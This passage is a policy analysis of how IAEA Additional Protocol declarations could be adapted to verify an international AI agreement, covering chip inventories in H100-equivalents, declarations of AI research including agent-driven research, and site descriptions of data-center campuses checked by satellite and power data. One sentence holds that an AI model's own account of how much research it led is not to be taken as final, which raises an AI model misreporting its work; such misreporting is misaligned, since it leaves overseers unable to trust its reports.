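The table mixes two definitions. Scher and colleagues start from 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI from 8-bit, which developers now use widely because it is faster. This usually makes little difference, since most chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. Scher and colleagues also give a version of the unit that multiplies speed by the number of bits, which for the H100 is 989 × 16, or 15,824. But some chips do not follow the doubling pattern, and a treaty would have to pick one method before anyone could say whether a cluster was over a limit.

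A bigger problem is that a chip's usefulness depends on more than its rated speed. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper. The H200 in the table, for example, performs exactly as many operations per second as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 runs one widely used language model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

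Over one year, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. A government that tracked only the H100-equivalents in a rival's declarations would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

Scher and colleagues add a limit on memory to the one on speed. Under their draft, a cluster must be declared if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or has more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. A room with eight H200s and four H100s counts as 12 H100-equivalents, which is under the speed limit. But eight H200s can hold a model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes, and the four H100s add 320, so the room exceeds the memory limit. The same room would not have to be declared under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website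 for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which limits only speed.

A count of H100-equivalents does not capture how chips are networked. A thousand accelerators with fast links between them can train one large model together, which would be much harder if the same chips were in separate offices. Under the draft, chips therefore count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together.

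The simplest remedy is for states to declare the model and number of their chips and how they are connected, and for the verifier to convert this information into H100-equivalents. Nuclear facilities similarly list their actual materials, from which anyone can calculate the effective kilograms. The old declarations would still be usable if a better unit replaced the H100-equivalent.

### What current proposals would have states declare

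The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most specific. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Their agreement, led by the US and China, is meant to prevent that by capping the scale of training and restricting some research. Within 120 days of its start, every party would have to move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

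The draft also requires reports on computation. Developers could train freely up to 10²² operations. Above that, they would have to report a run in advance, with its code, data and estimated total operations, and wait for approval from US and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10²⁴ would normally be illegal. The two sets of limits fit together, because 16 H100s at a realistic speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

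The fit is much worse for clusters that break the rules. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. But under their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days, so the register could be correct about everything it lists and still omit enough hardware to defeat the agreement.

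Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme around that distinction. They began with the IAEA's division between correct and complete declarations and adapted it to AI. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the declared training and use of models really happened as described,
- what happened was within the rules,
- nobody used the declared chips for anything else on a large scale,
- nobody has large undeclared clusters.

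The second item has no counterpart in the IAEA's pair of terms. Baker and colleagues added it because a developer might honestly declare something forbidden and hope nobody noticed.

AI agreements could require two kinds of declaration, one about who owns large clusters and one about what the clusters are doing. An agreement that capped the total computing power each state could own, for example, would need only the first. The verifier would need ownership declarations and a search for hidden clusters, but would have no reason to ask what anyone was computing. A chip inventory comes closest to doing what nuclear material accounting does under this kind of agreement.

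Ownership declarations are also less sensitive than declarations of use. A declaration of use would contain a company's most valuable secrets, including its weights and training methods. A list of data centers would help a competitor little, though it might help an air force choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is more reassuring for two superpowers that can deter each other than for a country in Iran's position.

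The distinction between owning and using chips also affects who should report them. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns. If both the cloud company and its customer declared the same chips, the national total would be too high. It seems better for the owner or the operator of the building to declare the inventory, and for any report on use to name the customer.

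According to Harack and colleagues, states could use existing hardware to verify a joint AI project to which they all contributed resources. They think states could also verify rules about what happens inside data centers, but only after five years of serious effort. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and reveal only the result. To rely on it, rival states would also need to inspect and monitor each other's hardware and build a neutral data center that both trusted.

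This fairly optimistic conclusion starts from pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they can, the inventory has to include small data centers too, and undeclared ones become harder to find. Counting chips does not itself require confidential computing. Satellite images, intelligence and records of power supply already give states a broad picture of one another's hardware, which they could use to check an inventory.

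Krawec instead reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, asks which could work for AI, and assesses three in detail. Krawec rates the feasibility of a public database of news, patents, shipping records and other open sources as high, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies rates medium, because companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. A mandatory "hardware inventory report" rates low. It would list every chip in a data center along with the processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling, and would go in confidence to a central authority.

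Krawec considers the idea conceptually sound but rates it low, seeing no body with the power to demand such reports. This objection is weaker for national inventories, since a government can order companies in its own territory to report their chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest. However, there would still be no one abroad whom other governments trusted to check the result.

Krawec also excludes the Additional Protocol, so the mapping does not cover the part of the IAEA's system that deals with workshops, exports and plans.

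### An inventory is not an expanded declaration

A chip inventory declaration would state how many AI accelerators a state or company holds and where they are. Reports on how those chips are used would add detail to it, as operating records do for a nuclear plant. An expanded declaration would cover related matters such as research, the manufacture and export of equipment, buildings and future plans. None of the four proposals separates the two declarations in exactly this way, and Scher and colleagues include items from both in one treaty.

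Suppose a company has finished a huge building with its own electrical substation and cooling plant, and is waiting for its first delivery of accelerators. A chip inventory would list zero chips there or omit the building. The IAEA could not see Iraq's unfinished enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat for much the same reason. An expanded declaration would include the building, so analysts could ask which chips were going into it and whether another state had reported exporting them.

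Exporters' and importers' reports can be checked against each other even if nobody knows the total number of chips, but only an inventory would show whether the chips that arrived were still there a year later.

No international agreement known to be in force in late 2026 requires states to submit either kind of declaration about AI. Krawec notes that no international regulatory body exists to receive one.

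For now, outsiders estimate the world's chips from company accounts, customs records and press reports. Epoch AI calculates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Companies do not disclose exact sales of most chips, and most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for sales span roughly a factor of two. If a state left a tenth of its chips out of an inventory, estimates this rough would probably not reveal it.

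## Research without nuclear material, and AI research

Engineers can design a centrifuge rotor, spin it in a vacuum and correct its balance for years before they need any uranium. Even an accurate account of nuclear material would not show this work. The IAEA's guidelines give centrifuges and the chemical apparatus that separates plutonium from spent fuel as examples of equipment that a state can develop to an advanced level without nuclear material. Under their safeguards agreements, states already report research that uses nuclear material, and Article 2.a.(i) of the Protocol extends reporting to research that does not.

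### What states must declare

The article covers research related to the nuclear fuel cycle that a state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone does on its behalf. Under the guidelines, research is covered even if the state only owns the laboratory or licenses the work. Research abroad counts too. In the guidelines' example, the fictional state of Ruritania declares a study of nuclear waste that its specialists are helping with in another country, Uratopia. Private research without state involvement falls under a weaker duty, and research that a state is only planning belongs in its ten-year plan.

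Article 18.a of the IAEA's model text limits fuel-cycle research to work on developing processes or systems in seven areas:

- conversion of nuclear material,
- enrichment,
- nuclear fuel fabrication,
- reactors,
- critical facilities, which are low-power assemblies for studying chain reactions,
- reprocessing,
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

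The Additional Protocol's definition of nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as research on industrial uses of radioisotopes; medical, hydrological and agricultural applications; health and environmental effects; and improved maintenance.

The list does not include bomb design. A state that worked on neutron initiators, as Iraq did, would not have to declare this under the article if the work used no nuclear material.

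### The two-question test

The first guidelines, from 1997, did little more than repeat the Protocol's wording, and both the IAEA and the states found that they needed something clearer. The 2004 version counts research as basic if it is meant to add to scientific knowledge and is neither aimed at an application nor motivated by one. In doubtful cases the state asks two questions:

1. If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application?
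2. Is that application, wholly or in part, directly related to developing one of the listed processes?

If both answers are yes, the state should declare the research. These are the guidelines' own examples:

| Research | Declare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring chemical reaction rates to develop a reprocessing method | Yes | Both answers are yes |
| Similar chemistry to recover a medical isotope from irradiated material | No | The application is not a listed process |
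| Simulations and feasibility studies for a listed process | Yes | They contribute to its development |
| Ways to remove heat from a reactor that has lost coolant | Yes | Safety is part of developing a reactor |
| Long-term health effects of low radiation doses | No | Health research is excluded |
| Movement of radioactive substances through the environment | No | Environmental research is excluded |
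| A device for checking a reactor's coolant pipes | No | Maintenance research is excluded |

The first two examples differ mainly in purpose, so a state might have to declare one chemist's work but not another's, even if both made similar measurements. A dishonest state could therefore describe its reprocessing research as medical, and the IAEA would need other evidence, such as purchases or environmental samples, to detect the deception. The guidelines advise states to consult the IAEA about cases that require judgment.

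### What an entry contains

An entry describes a programme or project in general terms. It gives the fuel-cycle stage and the exact location, and then

- the title of the research,
- a project number,
- the state's connection to it,
- a brief description of the work, including who does what if several organisations are involved,
- the objectives and how far the project has come,
- the intended application, if it is not obvious,
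- any partner organisation in another country and its location.

Each of Ruritania's five entries is a short paragraph. One covers a university project to simulate how fuel burns up in a reactor, which the researchers expect to finish in 2003. Another covers a study of what laser enrichment would cost, due at the end of 2002.

Entries this short become more useful once analysts can compare them with updates. In its first update, Ruritania reports that the university team found gaps in the data on certain isotopes, and that the sponsors have approved a side study and extended the main project to 2006. The laser study will now run until December 2003 so that it can cover every commercial laser system that might suit uranium. The laser extension may be ordinary thoroughness, but an analyst would want to know why Ruritania's interest in lasers was growing. A state that ends a project must report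 it one last time, so a project should not simply disappear from the declarations.

### AI research that needs few chips

AI developers usually try out a new training method on small models before using it on a large one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a team run such tests on a small cluster without declaring the chips or reporting the experiments. Even for a declared cluster, a chip inventory would reveal nothing about the method.

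Scher and colleagues worry about such research because better methods weaken any limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the most their draft would normally allow, would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report its training. The transformer alone, the design behind most of today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

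AI research can also be put to use sooner than nuclear research. A state with a better centrifuge design still has to make thousands of centrifuges and build a plant to house them, while a company with a better training method can use it on the chips it already has.

The closest published counterpart to the list in Article 18.a is probably *Article VIII* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VIII would restrict research, but a declaration could use the same categories. The table adds automated AI research as an illustration.

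| Area | What it covers | In *Article VIII*? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Ways to make the most advanced models more capable | Yes |
| Efficiency | Ways to develop or run models with fewer resources | Yes |
| Distributed training | Training across many locations or on consumer hardware | Yes |
| Other paradigms | Approaches to AI beyond machine learning | Yes |
| Chips | Better designs for AI chips, and better ways to make them | Yes |
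| Automated AI research | Using AI agents to develop new AI models | Not as a separate category |

Distributed training is on the list partly because it would make an agreement harder to verify. If developers could train a powerful model on thousands of home computers, inspecting data centers would achieve little.

An AI declaration could also copy the Protocol's exclusions, leaving out, for example, medical and agricultural uses of AI and studies of how AI affects its users. Like the nuclear list, it would not cover research on weapons, so a project to use existing models for cyberattacks would not have to appear in it.

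### The test applied to four AI projects

Suppose a company develops a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. If it works, the company can train models with less computation. The company should declare the project because this is a direct application and efficiency is a listed area.

An interpretability study tries to find out what happens inside a trained model. Researchers would not have to declare a study if they only wanted to know how a model represents dates, because that is basic science, or if they wanted to detect when a model is lying, because that application is not on the list. They would have to declare their work if they found that parts of the model did nothing useful and set out to remove them to make the model cheaper to run.

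A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance changes with its size, training data and the computation used to train it. A university group might work one out from published results to understand why larger models do better, which would be basic research. A company that ran the same analysis to decide how large its next model should be would have to declare the project. But if the university published its formula, the company could use that instead of running its own analysis.

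The fourth project is a safety method that also raises capability. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes harmful answers less common and makes the model better at following instructions. The second question is whether an application is related to a listed process "wholly or in part", so the developer should declare this method. The IAEA treats reactor safety the same way.

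The scaling-law example is the most serious problem for the test. Exempting basic research is fairly safe in nuclear science because a lot of development work separates measuring a reaction rate from running a reprocessing plant, and the state has to declare that work. In AI, a developer can sometimes put a published formula or a few lines of code straight into the next training run, so there may be no separate stage of applied research to declare.

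Purpose is also a poor test at a company that sells AI, because nearly all of its research might eventually improve a product. A strict reading of the first question would cover most of that research and exempt similar work at universities. This might be acceptable, because universities publish most of their work, so foreign governments can learn much more about it than they know about research at the companies.

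It might be better to check which methods developers use. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Declaration rules could use the same check without prohibiting anything, by requiring developers to file a research entry for each new method they use in a large training run. This check would reveal a new method only when a developer used it at scale, but it would not depend on anyone's account of their motives.

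Inspectors would have to read training code for this, and the Protocol offers little precedent. IAEA inspectors visiting a research location may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. Article 6 does not mention research notes or computer files, although the Board can approve further methods.

### Declaring research and banning it

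The Protocol does not stop Ruritania from studying laser enrichment, but under *Article VIII* some AI research would become illegal. A division of a new international agency would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research, and no party could fund, host, teach or publish it. The division would advise researchers on these boundaries and could change them as circumstances changed.

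*Article IX* describes how the parties would check compliance. Each government would need an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. International inspectors could

- interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on something close to them,
- monitor where these people were and who employed them,
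- place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. Both estimates may be going out of date, since AI agents can now supply some of the skills a team lacks.

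Monitoring people's movements would go far beyond the Protocol, under which states declare projects and places. The preamble to the model text also requires the IAEA to take account of the rights of individuals.

The exact boundary of the research covered matters much less if researchers only have to declare their work. Someone who misjudges it may write an unnecessary paragraph, but under a ban they might be punished. A declaration requirement can therefore use a broad definition that includes safety methods, while a ban with the same definition would stop some of the research intended to make AI safer.

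Combining the two could make declarations less honest. If the agency could reclassify a controlled project as banned, a laboratory that reported a promising method might lose the right to work on it. The laboratory would then have a reason to describe the method as vaguely as possible.

### Scientific freedom and trade secrets

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary in this case. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars, but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within AI.

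They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the current course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is strong only for readers who already expect the current course to lead to superintelligence.

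US law offers some precedent, since it treats certain nuclear information as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. But nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

A duty to declare research avoids most of these difficulties, because researchers remain free to do the work and publish it. Some might still be reluctant to register their projects with a government, though many academics would be exempt.

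Trade secrets are a harder problem for a declaration. Nobody could learn how to enrich uranium from an entry saying that Ruritania is studying two commercial lasers, but a valuable AI secret may be short enough to fit in the entry. If a company wrote that it had halved its training costs by changing the order of its data, a competitor would know what to try.

The Protocol's protections would help, since entries are general, states can ask for managed access, and the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. A company could write "research on training data" and explain the method only to inspectors, on its own premises.

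Outsiders have recently done something similar at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR reviewed internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

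Anthropic could remove confidential information before METR published its findings, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence it could not show.

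METR read a private version of Anthropic's own account of the risks from automated research, and could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

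An inspector can evidently learn a lot about secret research without publishing it. But Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and METR is not a competitor. An AI company would probably be more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival state.

### When agents do the research

METR's main finding complicates project-level declarations. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the previous rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. According to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

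OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives an October average of 5.7 days of agent work per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

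Agents still fail often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives further figures from the November report. Without help, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

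An entry under Article 2.a.(i) describes a project like Ruritania's laser study, in which a few people pursue one objective until an agreed date. Most OpenAI researchers now have at least four agents running at once at some point in a typical day. If OpenAI declared each line of work as a project, the declaration could have too many entries for anyone to read, but a single entry for a programme called "training efficiency" would be accurate but too broad to be of much use.

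The test's reliance on purpose also becomes more awkward. A researcher might ask agents to find out why a model makes a certain mistake, and the agents might find a cheaper way to train it. The project would then have an application that nobody intended.

For now, the best unit to declare may be an objective that a person has approved. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In the September report, high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

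That may not last. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the main phase of training.

A declaration could also state how much of the work agents do. An entry might look like this for an imaginary AI laboratory in Ruritania:

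- Objective: halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Work began in March.
- Staff: 12 researchers, with six days of agent work for each day of theirs.
- Agents' role: they write most of the code and run most of the experiments.
- Decisions reserved for people: which methods go into a full-scale training run.
- Computation: 8 percent of the laboratory's total, including what the agents themselves use.

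If the next entry listed the same 12 researchers but 60 days of agent work for each day of their own work, analysts would know to ask what had changed. They could also compare the entry with the laboratory's declared computation. Automated research should be easier to detect in records of computation than human research, because agents need chips even to think of a new training method and people don't.

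The entries would also have to cover research with older models. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models after early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra models fell by 59 percent. Other models received 17 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. A declaration limited to the most advanced models would have shown a sharp fall in research, although most of the computation had moved to other models.

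OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures voluntarily. OpenAI wants a legal requirement for AI companies, including itself, to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

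Anthropic's first measure shows how a laboratory might sort its research for a declaration. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how Anthropic's staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's contribution on a scale devised by Epoch AI. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 but did none of it entirely on its own.

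A verifier could manage a few hundred categories, choosing some and asking to see the underlying records. Some check of this kind would be necessary, because an AI model's own account of how much of the research it did should not be treated as final.

The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI measures how often agents succeed and Anthropic measures how much of the work agents lead. But both companies already use classifications from Epoch AI, so a common format may be possible soon.

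The Protocol's yearly timetable would be much too slow for AI research. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so a declaration covering 2025 and submitted on 15 May 2026 would presumably have given a figure close to zero. The share reached 26 percent three months later. States already report their nuclear exports every quarter, and declarations of automated research would need to be at least as frequent.

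## Descriptions of sites and buildings, and AI data-center campuses

Before 1991, the IAEA had no description of the buildings next to Iraq's declared reactors at Al Tuwaitha. Article 2.a.(iii) of the Protocol closes that gap by requiring a state to provide a map and describe every building on each nuclear site, including its use and, if the use doesn't make them obvious, its contents. An AI agreement could require the same information about data centers, since satellite images easily show the buildings but not what is inside.

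### What a site declaration contains

The IAEA's guidelines ask for one declaration per site and one entry per building, including temporary structures. Each entry gives the building's number of floors, approximate floor area and use. The site map should show the exact boundary, every building, and any roads, railways and rivers. If possible, it should also give the coordinates of at least one point, so that analysts can match the map to satellite images. Declaring a building's earlier uses is optional but helpful, especially if it once held nuclear material.

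Ruritania's declaration for its nuclear research center has 26 entries. They cover the reactor and the pilot enrichment plant, as well as a cafeteria of 1,100 square meters, a visitor center and four security gates. Listing even the ordinary buildings is useful because, if the list is meant to be complete, any building that appears in a satellite image but not on the list needs an explanation.

The Additional Protocol requires such detail because a declared nuclear site is a convenient place for undeclared work, with trained staff, equipment and services already there. An AI campus would offer similar cover. It already has a large power supply, cooling and fast networks, so one more hall there would attract less attention than a new building in open country.

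### Who draws the boundary

The state defines the boundary of a site in the design information it gives for a facility. Under the IAEA's model text, the site must also include nearby installations that provide or use "essential services", such as hot cells, waste plants and buildings for Annex I manufacturing. The guidelines add workshops, general stores, cooling towers and electrical substations. Ordinary utilities some distance away are not part of the site, but a training center or computing service just outside the fence is if the nuclear work depends on it, regardless of who owns it.

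This gives a state some room to draw a site's boundary so that it leaves out a building it would rather not declare. The guidelines do not forbid oddly shaped boundaries, but they recommend that the state attach an explanation if it seems to have moved a boundary to exclude something.

Ruritania attaches one for three buildings, B-1, B-2 and B-3. All three were inside the boundary it had earlier given the IAEA but are outside the new one. Scientists there once studied how to extract uranium from very low-grade ore, and stopped when they found it would cost more than the market price. Private companies then bought the buildings. Two now house bioengineering research and the third solid-state physics. The owners are willing to meet the IAEA, but say their work is highly proprietary.

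The sale should not decide whether the buildings belong to the site, because ownership is not supposed to affect that. The better argument for excluding them is that the uranium work has ended and the nuclear center no longer depends on them. Under the new boundary, inspectors can now enter B-1 only if they have a question to resolve.

### Neighbouring places and operating records

Article 2.b.(ii) partly offsets the state's control of the site boundary. If the IAEA thinks a place outside a site may be functionally related to it, the IAEA can ask what goes on there and who is responsible. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer.

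In the guidelines' example, the IAEA asks about three places and Ruritania replies about five weeks later. One of the places, 2.4 km from the research center, is a pair of metal warehouses where the state railway stores heavy-duty transport casks. An analyst might well ask what the casks carry. The reply leaves the site boundary unchanged, but Ruritania could redraw it in its next yearly update.

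Article 2.a.(ii) covers operating records from places that regularly use nuclear material. The IAEA proposes records that would make its inspections more effective or efficient, and the state must provide them only if it agrees. The guidelines suggest crane movements, transfers of empty spent-fuel casks and maintenance schedules, which could make short-notice inspections more useful. A data center could share its delivery schedule, planned shutdowns and hourly power use in the same way. Requiring consent suits such records because they vary between sites and may be commercially sensitive.

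### A declaration for an AI campus

The campus below is invented. Its declaration follows the Protocol's format but adds electrical capacity, which the IAEA does not ask for. The chip numbers would come from Ruritania's separate chip inventory declaration, which the site entries would cite.

| Building | What the entry would show | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Halls A and B | One floor, 6,000 m² each; AI training; 20,000 Nvidia H100s in each | Cooling equipment in satellite images, power use, a count during a visit |
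| Hall C | One floor, 3,000 m²; leased to a foreign company for web hosting; up to 8 MW of computing equipment | Its own power meter, exporters' reports, a visit |
| Substation | 100 MW, serving only the campus | Satellite images, the grid operator's records |
| On-site generation | Four gas turbines, 40 MW in all; 50 diesel generators for backup | Aerial photographs, air-quality permits |
| Cooling plant | 40 air-cooled chillers | The number of chillers and fans in satellite images |
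| Network building | One floor, 400 m²; fibre links to one other campus | Equipment orders, the other campus's declaration, a visit |
| Staging warehouse | One floor, 2,500 m²; 2,000 H100s in boxes | Delivery records, serial numbers |

Several of these entries describe features that anyone can see in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise them. Backup generators stand in rows close to the main hall, and cooling units have fans on top. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Fans can also suggest whether a hall is running. Epoch AI judged that one building on Huawei's campus at Horinger, China, was operating, partly because the fans on its cooling towers had left coloured motion traces in the image.

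Images have already contradicted a company's announcement. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-center developer, announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that some of the foundations had still not been laid less than three weeks before the announcement, and that the steelwork was at best nearing completion in August. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

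Other entries are harder to check from outside. Substations in hot countries may be indoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips. The network building would look like any other small building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as sensors, interviews and security features in the chips.

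The staging warehouse matters because chips in boxes use no electricity and leave a trace only in delivery records. If other states had reported exporting 42,000 H100s to the campus and the halls held 40,000, the warehouse should contain 2,000. If inspectors found 500, Ruritania would have to account for the other 1,500.

Outsiders can work out a good deal about a real campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes eight buildings in Texas, each with an estimated 103 MW of computing equipment, which together have the capacity of about a million H100s. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, based on different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

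Such estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A declaration would give outsiders a specific number to check.

The declaration would also have to be updated often enough to keep pace with construction. By Epoch AI's estimates, two of the Abilene buildings were fully operational at the end of 2025 and all eight by November 2026. Under the Protocol's timetable, a state would not have to report the other six until 15 May 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

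### From chips to megawatts

Inspectors could check whether Halls A and B contain 40,000 H100s by calculating how much electricity that many chips should use and comparing the result with a meter reading. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more readily.

An H100 alone uses up to 700 watts, but it normally sits in a server with seven others, along with processors, memory and fans. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure, putting 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or about 1,300 watts per chip.

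Real servers draw less than their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW, or 1,050 watts per chip, while training models. Epoch AI then multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover networking and other computing equipment. It multiplies again by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, to cover cooling and other overheads at peak.

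| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1,050 W | 1,275 W |
| 40,000 chips | 42 MW | 51 MW |
| With other computing equipment (× 1.14) | 48 MW | 58 MW |
| With cooling and other overheads (× 1.2 or × 1.4) | 57 MW | 81 MW |

If the meter for the two halls and their cooling shows 75 MW at full load, the declaration passes. But 75 MW is consistent with anything from about 37,000 to 52,000 H100s, so Ruritania could be running 12,000 undeclared chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations. Under their assumptions about speed, the 12,000 chips would exceed that limit in about a day.

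Inspectors could narrow the range by metering the cooling separately and testing a few racks under a known workload, but some error would remain. Vercellino and colleagues put the error in Nvidia's own power readings at about 5 percent, equivalent to 2,000 of the 40,000 chips. Engineers at Meta found that the power supplies in their racks consistently overstated consumption, and corrected the readings against sensors that each cover several racks (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*).

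The meter is also less informative when the halls are not at full load. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. An operator could run undeclared chips and attribute the extra electricity to busier use of the declared ones. To check that claim, analysts would need records of how the halls were used at the time, which an agreement modelled on Article 2.a.(ii) could provide.

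A site's power capacity alone does not determine how many chips it holds. Ardestani and colleagues describe a Meta site with five buildings and 150 MW of power. They calculated that it could power 74,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the maximum setting of 1,200 watts each, or 86,000 at 960 watts. Meta planned for the lower setting because more chips running slightly slower would do more work in total, and it installed about 83,000.

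The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a new estimate of which chips Huawei's Wuhu data center contains. This cut the site's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but its estimated power only from 199 to 197 MW. A state should therefore declare the model, number and power setting of its chips.

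### Shared buildings

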